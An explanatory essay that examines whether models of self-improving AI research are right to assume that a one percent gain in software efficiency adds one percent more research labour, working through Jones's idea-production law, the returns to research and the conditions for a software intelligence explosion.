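# Does a one percent gain in AI efficiency add one percent more research labour? An assumption in models of AI progress

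## How models of self-improving AI research work

Models of self-improving AI research are equations for how fast AI software gets better when AI systems do some or all of the work of improving it. Most adapt a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for how human researchers produce ideas. They replace human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, with AI systems, whose numbers and skill can grow as fast as the software improves. Each improvement in the software then adds to the research labour available for the next one, and a few exponents determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. One of those exponents sets how much extra research labour a company gets from more efficient software.

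Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of an AI system, each of which does the work of one human researcher. If its engineers halve the computing power needed to run the system, the company can run 20,000 copies on the same chips, which doubles its research labour. If the engineers had instead halved the computing power needed to train the system, the company could not run any more copies. It could use the saved computing power to train a better system, but someone would then have to judge how many ordinary researchers it would take to match the work of 10,000 better ones. Modellers commonly assume that doubling efficiency doubles research labour in both cases.

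This assumption mattered little a few years ago, but as of late 2026 AI systems do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Anthropic reports that the portion of its research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates that after full automation the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if diminishing returns stay as mild as past data suggest and no other bottleneck appears. The estimate assumes that research labour rises in exact proportion to the quality of the software.

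### Efficiency, software and labour

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one percent change in another, with everything else fixed. For a power law Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as the slope of Y against X on logarithmic axes. If a is 0.5, one percent more X gives about half a percent more Y. Larger changes have to be calculated from the power law itself. Doubling X multiplies Y by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so Y rises by about 41% rather than 50%.

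Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Training efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system of given ability, so if that requirement falls from 1,000 units to 250, training efficiency rises fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its original training objective fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Running efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to use the finished system. OpenAI measured both kinds of efficiency for image recognition, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) summarises the results. The computing power needed to run a system of constant quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the computing power needed to train one fell 44-fold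 between 2012 and 2019. Those figures imply that running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. The two rates need not be this close for other tasks or periods.

Most of these models represent the whole state of AI software with one number, the software level, written A. If A is 1 today, a fourfold gain in whatever the modeller is measuring raises it to 4. It is less clear what A should measure. Chan and colleagues want it to cover both efficiency gains (the same tasks for less computing power) and capability gains (tasks that earlier systems could not do), but they concede that nobody yet knows how to weigh one against the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) more sharply criticises models in the Jones tradition for measuring research in units of efficiency and so ignoring the difference altogether.

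Effective research labour, L, is the total of human and AI work, measured in units of one human researcher's work. Chan and colleagues show one way to estimate it. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and it applies only to a future system that matches expert researchers and needs no more computing power to run than today's models. The size of this workforce matters less here than how much it changes when A changes.

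That response is the passthrough exponent, η: the percentage rise in effective research labour from a one percent rise in the software level, with computing power fixed. As a formula,

L = k A^η,

where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. If η is 1, doubling A doubles labour. If η is 0.5, doubling A adds 41%; if η is 1.2, it adds 130%. The one-for-one assumption is the choice η = 1.

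### Jones's law of idea production

In the growth models of the early 1990s, a larger research workforce meant faster economic growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model in which it disappears. At its centre is a law for the rate at which technology improves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it in the form that has become usual in work on AI:

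dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

On the left is the speed of progress, the amount by which A rises per unit of time. L is research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of a researcher. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to think with:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

More labour pushes the growth rate up with strength λ, and the progress already made drags it down with strength β.

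The labour exponent λ is the percentage rise in the speed of progress from one percent more labour at the same moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Modellers usually keep λ at or below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's results and spend effort on coordination, which economists call stepping on toes. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites evidence for a value below 1, a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input. But the upper limit of 1 is only a convention. Jones allows any positive value, and Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, an average of estimates from three branches of AI research.

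The difficulty exponent β describes how fast proportional gains get harder to find as A rises. It is positive if researchers pick the easy improvements first. With β at 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve. Older papers write φ for 1 − β, so a β of 0.2 is a φ of 0.8. If β is between 0 and 1 and labour is constant, absolute gains keep getting larger even though percentage gains shrink.

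The main evidence on how much harder ideas get to find comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with rates of improvement across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The pace held steady for decades, but sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, points out that if β had been zero, the growth rate of chip density would have risen 18-fold along with the effort instead of staying flat. He converts this into a β of about 0.2, at the low end of what the group found. The value is about 3 for the American economy as a whole (taking λ as 1) and around 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

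The sign of β is about as well supported as anything in this literature, but its size varies more than thirtyfold between fields, so a modeller cannot assume that a value from semiconductors or farming will fit AI software. Chan and colleagues add two cautions about applying this evidence to AI. First, Bloom and colleagues measured research input by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, and the returns to labour alone should be lower. Second, economists have checked such laws mostly against growth of a few percent a year (chip density is an exception), which is far slower than any growth that could be called an explosion.

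### Why constant labour means slowing progress

If the research workforce never changes, the numerator in the growth-rate equation stays constant while the denominator rises with every improvement, so the growth rate falls. For example, if λ and β are both 1, and units are chosen so that the software level A starts at 1 and gains 1 a year, A grows by 100% in the first year (from 1 to 2), 50% in the second (from 2 to 3) and 33% in the third (from 3 to 4). A keeps rising, but only linearly. For other positive values of β, A eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β, which is slower than any exponential.

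To keep the growth rate steady, labour has to grow fast enough for L^λ to keep pace with A^β. That happens when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of labour. This ratio is r, which Erdil and colleagues, after Bloom and colleagues, call the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

If r is 0.5, a workforce that grows 4% a year sustains 2% annual growth in A. Jones concluded from this that the economy's long-run growth depends on how fast the population of potential researchers grows.

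There is a second way to read r, and it is the one most writers on AI use. When research input grows exponentially, cumulative input doubles as often as current input does, and A doubles r times for each of those doublings. An r of 2 therefore means that doubling all the research ever done on a technology makes it four times better. (When λ is 1, this relation also holds in the long run for inputs that grow in other ways.)

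### Letting the software supply the labour

Human researchers do not multiply because a piece of software improved. AI researchers can, and this is what changes the outlook. Suppose AI systems do all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and experiments need no scarce resource. Putting L = k A^η into the law gives

growth rate of A = c A^(λη − β),

where c collects the constants. The growth rate now rises as the software improves if λη is greater than β, which is the same as saying that η times r is greater than 1. If the product is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, it slows down. With the one-for-one assumption η drops out, and the test becomes the one that most papers print: r above 1 for acceleration, r equal to 1 for steady exponential growth, r below 1 for a slowdown.

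Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition using a method that helps when a model has more parts. They treat each route by which better software affects further improvement as a feedback loop, multiply the elasticities along each loop, and add the results. The two loops here are the direct effect of A on its own improvement, with strength 1 − β, and its effect through research labour, with strength λη. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the total to exceed 1.

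Forethought illustrates the model with a simple example that needs no calculus. A fixed stock of hardware runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the system's running efficiency. After two months the same hardware runs two researchers, and the pace of progress then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. The first three rows below are Forethought's cases, with r calculated for each. The fourth row uses the same paper counts as the third and changes only η.

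| Papers for each successive doubling | r | η | Researchers at work | Months per doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 0.63 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | steady exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1.71 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | accelerates |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1.71 | 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2 | 2, 2.1, 2.25 | slows down |

In the third row, the work per doubling grows by half each time while the workforce doubles, so each doubling comes faster than the last. In the fourth row, the work still grows by half, but each doubling of efficiency adds only 41% more labour, so the doublings no longer speed up. With these numbers, they speed up only if η is above 0.585, which is 1/r.

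A run like the one in the third row is called a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with computing hardware fixed. Taken literally, its doublings add up to infinite progress in eight months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen; the usual view is that the equation describes part of the path and fails once the software nears some practical or physical limit. The exponents may also change before then. Progress can still be fast even when it is slowing down. In a Forethought example with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35% longer, and the software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

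In this algebra, a machine able to design better machines does not necessarily set off an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find quickly enough to prevent one. In the first row of the table, for example, AI does all the research and progress still slows. Cunningham and colleagues make this point in reply to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

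The formula L = k A^η also assumes that people contribute almost nothing. As long as they do part of the work, total labour responds less to changes in A. If humans and AI each supply half of effective labour and the two add up, a one percent rise in the AI half raises the total by half a percent. An η of 1 is therefore mainly a claim about research after full automation, and a forecast that applies it to earlier years has to account for the human share separately.

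### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A one percent rise in the software level, A, raises research labour by η percent, which raises the speed of progress by λη percent. The rise in A also makes the next proportional gain β percent harder to get. If η is 0.8, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, labour rises by 0.8%, which alone would raise the growth rate by 0.4%, but the added difficulty lowers it by 0.3%. The growth rate ends up 0.1% higher, so the process accelerates slowly.

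The labour exponent λ and the passthrough exponent η measure different things, but they affect the result only through their product. An η of 1 with a λ of 0.5 therefore gives exactly the same path for A as an η of 0.5 with a λ of 1. In the first case, doubling A gives the company twice as many researchers, but they get in each other's way. In the second, it gives the company only 41% more researchers, who work without getting in each other's way. Someone who observes only the software's improvement cannot tell these cases apart, though they describe different companies and call for different measurements.

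The phrase "the exponent is set to one" can mean either λ = 1, so that no work is lost to duplication, or η = 1, so that labour rises in proportion to software. Forethought's graphs of software progress use both simplifications. Ord allows λ to be less than 1 but writes labour as computing power times A, which fixes η at 1. Whether one percent more efficiency adds one percent more research labour depends on η, so an argument that researchers duplicate each other's work does not bear on it.

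The returns to research, r, measure λ relative to β and do not include η. (Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point when η is 1.) Researchers have estimated r from periods in which people did the research and better software did little to enlarge the workforce, so the data behind those estimates provide almost no evidence about η. A modeller who concludes that an explosion follows because r is above 1 is assuming that η is 1, without evidence from the same data. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, acceleration requires an η above 0.72.

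## Choosing a measure of software progress, and why the exponent is set to one

Whether η exceeds a threshold such as 0.72 depends on what the software level A measures, because a one percent gain on one measure may be a half percent gain on another. If A measures running efficiency, modellers can derive that η is exactly 1. For any other measure, they have to assume that η is 1 or define A so that it is.

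### Counting copies on a fixed stock of chips

Let C be the computing power that a company uses to run AI researchers, in units chosen so that one AI researcher needs one unit when A is 1. If A is running efficiency, a researcher needs 1/A units by definition. The number of copies the company can run is the computing power it has divided by the computing power each copy needs:

C ÷ (1/A) = CA

If each copy does the work of one human researcher, effective research labour is

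L = CA

This is the general formula L = kA^η with k equal to C and η equal to 1.

Ord puts this labour into Jones's law:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing this equation by A gives the earlier growth-rate equation for full automation with η set to 1, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling. With the values swapped, it falls by 13%. As before, the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1. The stock of chips affects only the constant multiplier. With λ at 0.6, ten times the chips would make progress about four times as fast at every level of A, but would not change whether it speeds up or slows down.

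### What has to hold for the exponent to be exactly one

Setting η to one depends on several conditions. One is that AI does all the research, as Ord points out in a footnote. If humans still do some of it, and human and AI work add up, η falls to the AI share of total labour. A company with 1,000 human researchers has an η of 0.09 when its AI systems do the work of 100 people, and 0.91 when they do the work of 10,000. η should therefore rise over time in a model that starts before full automation.

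The computing power used to run AI researchers, C, also has to stay fixed. A company that halves the cost of running its AI researchers may move some of the chips to experiments or training. If it cuts C from 10,000 units to 8,000 while efficiency, A, doubles from 1 to 2, its workforce grows from 10,000 to 16,000 researchers. An η of 0.68 would have given the same 60% gain with C unchanged. Someone who looked only at the size of the workforce would therefore conclude that η was below one, when the smaller gain came from the company moving chips to other work.

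Third, the gain has to apply to every research task. Suppose an AI researcher uses half its computing power to write code and half to analyse results, and an improvement halves the computing power needed to write code only. Each researcher then needs 25% less computing power, so the company can run 33% more of them. A modeller who measured efficiency on a coding test would record a doubling of A, and the true η for that measure would be 0.42. Such uneven gains are normal. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance with a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, but not a hundredfold difference between tests.

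L also has to count the copies before any loss from working in parallel, which belongs in λ.

The derivation holds even if AI researchers need a lot of compute. Forethought considers the possibility that the first systems able to automate all AI research will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Doubling running efficiency would still double that amount of work, because the extra thinking time lowers the constant k but does not change the exponent.

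Setting the exponent to one does require the copies to be equally good before and after the improvement. Forethought makes this explicit in the model with papers and doublings described earlier, where the artificial researchers can come to need less compute to run but never become more productive.

### Better systems instead of more copies

Gains in training efficiency don't meet that last condition, because a company that uses the saved compute to train a more capable system improves its AI researchers without adding to their number. Chan and colleagues treat this as a separate case. C can no longer be divided by 1/A, since 1/A is now the compute needed to train a system rather than to run one.

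Chan and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It concerns how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth, and the derivation for running efficiency doesn't support it. Because both cases end in the same equation, a reader can't tell from the equation alone which one a forecast relies on.

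Capability gains, the case without a derivation, may also be the more important case in practice. Forethought compares OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper and faster GPT-3.5, with GPT-4, a more capable successor. It reports that developers are generally much more excited by improvements like GPT-4 and tend to use the most powerful model they can get, and it concludes that new capabilities matter much more than pure efficiency gains. This is an informal judgement about how people use the models, and research inside an AI company might be different, but it suggests that the exact result covers the smaller part of software progress.

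### Changing the units changes the exponent

Suppose that η is some number other than 1 for the measure a modeller happens to have. The modeller can define a new variable

B = A^η

Substituting B = A^η into L = kA^η gives L = kB, so one percent more B adds exactly one percent more labour. The exponent of 1 follows from the definition of B and requires no new fact about AI.

The change has a cost elsewhere in the model. In percentage terms B grows η times as fast as A, and A^β is the same thing as B^(β/η), so Jones's law turns into

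growth rate of B = ηδL^λ / B^(β/η)

The labour exponent is still λ, but the difficulty exponent has changed from β to β/η. The returns to research, measured in B, are λ divided by β/η, which equals ηr. With a passthrough exponent of 1, acceleration requires these returns to exceed 1, so the condition is

ηr > 1

The same condition applied to A. Changing the variable moves η from the labour equation into the returns to research without changing the forecast.

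The example with papers shows this. In the last row of the earlier table, successive doublings of A took 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, and the next would take 6.75. With η at 0.5, B doubles each time A quadruples, so the first doubling of B takes 2 + 3 = 5 papers and the second takes 4.5 + 6.75 = 11.25. If progress is measured by A, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, so r is 1.71, which suggests an explosion. If it is measured by B, each doubling takes 2.25 times as many, so r is only 0.85. The researchers, papers and dates are the same in both cases, and progress slows down either way. An r above 1 is therefore evidence of an explosion only once the modeller has said what is doubling.

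B measures software by the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies. For a modeller who adopts this measure, η = 1 is true by definition. The value of r remains uncertain, and must then be estimated from data on how far labour per chip has risen as research effort has grown. The one-for-one assumption is an empirical claim only if A measures something else, such as training efficiency.

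Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes such a conversion. It counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies in parallel, which makes η equal to 1 by definition. But the best data Davidson and Houlden could find were in other units. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had estimated that the training efficiency of image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden judged that one doubling of training efficiency, used to train a better system, is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. They therefore doubled the estimate of r from 1.4 to 2.8, before adjusting it for other reasons, and halved software's doubling time from 6 months to 3.

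That factor of two is η for software measured by training efficiency. The evidence for it, which the next section examines, is thin. The procedure is sound, but a modeller can go wrong in three ways. Using the r of 1.4 with η set to 1 gives a product of 1.4, half of what Davidson and Houlden's judgement implies. Using the converted r of 2.8 with an η of 2, to reflect that better systems are worth more than extra copies, counts the same effect twice and gives 5.6. Converting r but keeping the 6-month doubling time gives the right answer about acceleration but starts the forecast at half the right speed.

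An appendix to the same paper covers the case where the company uses better training methods only to make its systems run on less compute. It uses a rule for dividing training compute between model size and the amount of data, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with a language model called Chinchilla. On Forethought's reading, a fourfold gain in training efficiency raises running efficiency by between two and four times, which gives an exponent between 0.5 and 1. The same improvement in training can thus have an η of about 2 if the company uses it to get better researchers and the guess about them is right, or as little as 0.5 if the company uses it to get more researchers.

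### Who makes the assumption

Ord traces the idea to Solomonoff's 1985 essay *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, which forecast self-improving AI for some time between 1991 and 2045, and to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who published similar equations in 1999. In their models, AI labour sped up Moore's law, so the improvement was in hardware. This makes it easier to justify treating efficiency gains as added labour. If a fixed budget buys twice as much computing power, it can run twice as many copies of the same program, and nobody has to decide how much better the program has become.

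The recent models are about software, where A can mean several things. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work of Erdil and colleagues, assumes that AI does all the research and that the amount of computing power is constant. It writes research effort as E = cA, where c is the stock of computing power and A is the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation produces.

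*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a larger system. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Ord describes the paper's A as computational efficiency, in a situation where AI can do research as well as a person. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years.

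| Work | What a rise in A means | Why η is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | More human-equivalent research hours from the same computation | Definition |
| Forethought, model with papers | Less computing power to run each researcher | Derivation |
| Forethought, main analysis | More cognitive output, counted as if efficiency had risen | Definition |
| Forethought, Davidson and Houlden | An improvement as useful as more parallel copies | Definition |
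| Davidson and colleagues, as Ord describes them | Higher computational efficiency | Derivation |
| Chan and colleagues, running efficiency | Less computing power to run a system of given ability | Derivation |
| Chan and colleagues, training efficiency | Less computing power to train a system of given ability | Assumption |

Most of these modellers can justify the exponent in their labour equation, because they have either derived it or defined it. Problems arise when they use data. Epoch AI defines A in research hours, but its estimate of r for image recognition uses training efficiency. Its estimate for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, uses sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to reach a given score. Epoch AI warns that neither measure exactly matches the model, so an r of 1 is not always the point at which progress starts to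 accelerate. Its other estimates use measures closer to running efficiency, but they are for a chess engine and two kinds of mathematical solver, none of which does AI research.

Forethought gives a similar warning about the image recognition data, which it says "cannot straightforwardly be interpreted as a condition for an SIE" (software intelligence explosion). It still regards the data as favourable, because companies can turn training gains into more capable systems. That may be right, but it amounts to claiming that η is large enough for training efficiency, which needs separate evidence.

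### How one number came to cover both kinds of efficiency

An earlier model shows where the single software variable fits most naturally. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) introduces a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might improve as it approaches and passes human level. In this framework, capabilities rise continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. A slide presentation, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives the central definition:

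effective compute = compute × quality of AI algorithms

The effective compute used in training determines how capable the AI is, and more capable AI can automate more tasks. In this formula, the quality of algorithms measures training efficiency. If it doubles, the company can train a system that would otherwise have needed twice as many chips.

Models of what happens after full automation need a number that converts software into researchers, because no research tasks remain to automate and better software can speed up research only by supplying more labour. Davidson and Houlden write L = dS, where L is research labour, S is the level of software and d is a constant. S now has to measure the effect of software on the size of the workforce, whereas in the definition of effective compute it measured the effect on training.

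One way to justify a single variable is to show that the two kinds of efficiency have improved at about the same rate. Forethought tries this for language models. Epoch AI had estimated that their training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the number of words a user could get per dollar, at equal quality, had doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. Forethought thought the training estimate understated progress because it left out improvements made after the main training run, and the words-per-dollar estimate overstated it because it included cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. It therefore chose a doubling time between the two estimates, about 6 months, for both kinds of efficiency.

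The compromise is reasonable as a rough guess at the pace of progress, but it can't establish η. Taken at face value, the two figures mean that running efficiency doubled 2.2 times for every doubling of training efficiency, and treating them as equal replaces 2.2 with 1. Even an exact match would show only that the two trends coincided. Engineers can, for example, reduce the compute needed to run a finished model by storing its numbers at lower precision, without learning anything about how to train one. If such methods stop yielding gains while training keeps improving, or the other way round, the historical ratio will no longer hold.

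Modellers often use training efficiency because it is what researchers usually measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Better data counts fully as a gain in training efficiency, but it doesn't change the compute needed to run a model of a given size. It improves running efficiency only if it lets a smaller model do the same work.

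### The reasons modellers give

Davidson and Houlden say they wrote their equations to have fewer parameters, and ones they could estimate directly from the evidence. Forethought likewise reduces the question of whether an explosion occurs to a single number, r. It points out that researchers can estimate r before AI automates any research, by comparing the growth of the human research workforce with the improvement in software. If η is unknown, that comparison is not enough, because it contains almost no evidence about how much research labour better software adds.

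Setting η to 1 avoids having to measure it, but barely simplifies the algebra. With another exponent, L = kA^η is still a power law, the growth rate of A is still a constant times a power of A, and the condition for acceleration is only one symbol longer.

Ord gives a different reason for measuring progress by computational efficiency, which is that it avoids "extremely thorny issues of how to measure intelligence". If the system stays equally capable and only needs less compute to run, the modeller can count copies without measuring how intelligent they are. Ord acknowledges that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that there is still no model of an explosion in intelligence itself. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The next section discusses this argument.

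This reason holds only if A measures running efficiency alone. If A also includes capability gains, the modeller again has to measure intelligence, by deciding how many extra copies a given gain in ability is worth. Davidson and Houlden say that their answer involves speculative assumptions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right weights. They set the issue aside to write down their model and return to it when they list the uncertainties in r. They note that existing estimates use training efficiency, and that it is unknown whether the returns to research would be similar for running efficiency. A proper estimate would combine the two.

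A small extension of the model shows what that would take. Let R be running efficiency and T training efficiency, and suppose that the company uses all its training gains to build better systems. If one percent more T is worth θ percent more labour, then

L = CRT^θ

A modeller who wants a single number might multiply the two efficiencies and call the result A, so that A = RT. If a share s of each percentage gain in A comes from running efficiency and the rest from training efficiency, then

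η = s + (1 − s)θ

With θ at 0.5, an even split gives an η of 0.75. If engineers shift their attention so that only a fifth of the gain comes from running efficiency, η drops to 0.6. With θ at 2, the same shift raises η from 1.5 to 1.8. The exponent η therefore depends partly on what the engineers choose to work on, and it can change during a forecast. A modeller can prevent this by defining A as RT^θ, which makes η equal to 1 whatever the engineers do, but that definition requires a value for θ, which nobody yet knows, according to Chan and colleagues. Using A = RT and setting η to 1 in effect assumes that θ is 1.

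## Checking the claim that labour rises by at least one percent

When the software level measures training efficiency, modellers assume that η is 1 without deriving it. They do have an argument that the assumption is cautious. Forethought's first paper on the subject gives a version of it in a footnote. A company can put a training gain towards cheaper running or towards a more capable model, though not fully towards both, so software must be improving at least as fast as efficiency alone, and probably much faster. For a one percent gain in efficiency, the argument runs as follows:

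1. The company can use the gain to run one percent more copies of its present system.
2. It can instead use the gain to build a better system.
3. It will do so only if the better system adds more research labour than the extra copies would.
4. So the gain adds at least one percent to research labour.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because a company that picks the better of two options does at least as well as with either one. But the minimum this sets for η is only as high as the value of the first option. If a one percent efficiency gain lets the company run half a percent more copies, the same reasoning shows only that η is at least 0.5.

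Ord's remark that an efficiency-only model is "something of a lower bound" rests on a slightly different choice, about what the AI researchers work on next. An AI that pursued only efficiency would progress no faster than one that was also free to make itself more intelligent. Ord defines A as running efficiency, so the first premise is true by definition.

That is a good reason to think Ord's model is conservative about total progress, but it doesn't apply to a model whose A is training efficiency. Suppose a month of research could either double training efficiency or raise running efficiency by 40%. Researchers who choose well will add at least 40% to research labour that month. A modeller who records a doubling of A and sets η to 1 has added 100%, but Ord's argument supports adding only 40%.

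### A training gain does not make a model cheaper to run

A gain in training efficiency alone doesn't change how much compute each copy needs to run. If the number of chips for running AI researchers is fixed, the gain allows no extra copies, so the first premise is false.

The company can run some extra copies by moving chips from training to running. Suppose it splits its computing power equally between the two and wants its systems to stay at the same level of ability. (This can be a split of chip time, since the chips that train a system can run it afterwards.) When training efficiency doubles, training needs a quarter of the total instead of half. The company moves the freed quarter to running, raising its share from a half to three quarters, so it can run 1.5 times as many copies. The next doubling frees only an eighth of the total.

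| Doublings of training efficiency | Share used for training | Share used for running | Copies, compared with the start | η over the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 | |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 1.75 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 6.25% | 93.75% | 1.875 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 2 | 0 |

However many times training efficiency doubles, the company can never run more than twice its original number of copies, because that is how many it could run if training took no compute. The first one percent gain in training efficiency does add 0.99% to the number of copies, which may be why the premise sounds right. But that holds only at the start and with compute split equally between training and running copies. An explosion needs many doublings, and by the third, further gains in training efficiency add very few copies.

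For other splits, let f be the fraction of computing power that goes to training, and let g be the factor by which training efficiency has risen. The number of copies is then multiplied by

(1 − f/g) / (1 − f)

The starting value of η is f/(1 − f), and the number of copies can never rise by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f). If training takes a tenth of the total, η starts at 0.11 and the company can never add more than 11% to its workforce this way. A small fraction may be realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, while nearly all the rest went to experiments. (Better training methods can make experiments cheaper too, but that is a different effect from running more researchers.)

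The company could also use the better methods to train a smaller model with the same ability, so that each copy takes less computing power to run. Davidson and Houlden's appendix on efficiency bases its range of 0.5 to 1 for η on this route. Suppose a new method lets a model Z times smaller match the old one. Each copy then needs 1/Z as much computing power to run. Training needs 1/Z² as much, because each piece of training data takes 1/Z as much computation and, under the Chinchilla rule, the smaller model needs only 1/Z as many pieces. A hundredfold gain in training efficiency therefore comes with a tenfold gain in running efficiency, which gives an η of 0.5, the lower end of the range. Unlike moving chips, this can continue for as long as the models can keep shrinking.

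The upper end of the range applies to improvements that reduce the compute needed to train AI models and the compute needed to run them by the same factor. Forethought expects many improvements to do this.

The similar historical growth rates of the two kinds of efficiency don't justify the first premise, because some gains in running efficiency come from work that doesn't improve training. If the company trains smaller models, the first option yields between 0.5% and 1% more copies for each 1% gain in training efficiency alone, and the argument doesn't support a minimum above 0.5%.

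### Whether the company can build a better system, and for whom

The second premise, that the company can build a better system instead, is true of most training gains seen so far. It is less certain when the stock of chips stops growing, because some methods only help much at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves performance greatly when training compute is high but relatively little when it is low.

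Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is fixed at 100 units, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 does nothing because the company has too few chips to use the better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence, in which researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips each year, and might find other methods if they knew the supply was fixed.

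Building the better system also takes time, and Chan and colleagues note that long training runs can take three months or more. A change that lets the AI use less compute to run can enlarge the workforce on the day engineers install it, but an improvement in training helps only once the next model is ready. A company also has to commit to the training run before it knows how good a researcher the new model will be, so at best it chooses the option it expects to be worth more.

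The third premise has a bigger problem, because "worth more" could mean worth more in revenue or in research. AI companies sell access to their models, so they may train a better model because customers will pay for it. Suppose a company could use a 1% efficiency gain either to run 1% more copies or to train a better model that raises revenue by 2% but does only 0.5% more research. If it wants revenue, it will train the better model, and its research labour will rise by only 0.5%.

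This can happen in a model by Cunningham and colleagues, which separates narrow capabilities, which help AI systems improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so an AI system that is much better at customer service or image generation could earn more without speeding up AI progress at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids the problem by assuming that the company always divides its people and chips in the way that produces the most research.

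Most of the evidence that better systems are more useful than cheaper ones is about commercial value. Forethought argues that AI has become economically important over the past decade mainly because it gained new capabilities, and much less because old ones became cheaper. It concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since the new capabilities came partly from more hardware. Even if they hadn't, the evidence would be about what customers want, while η depends on what helps with research.

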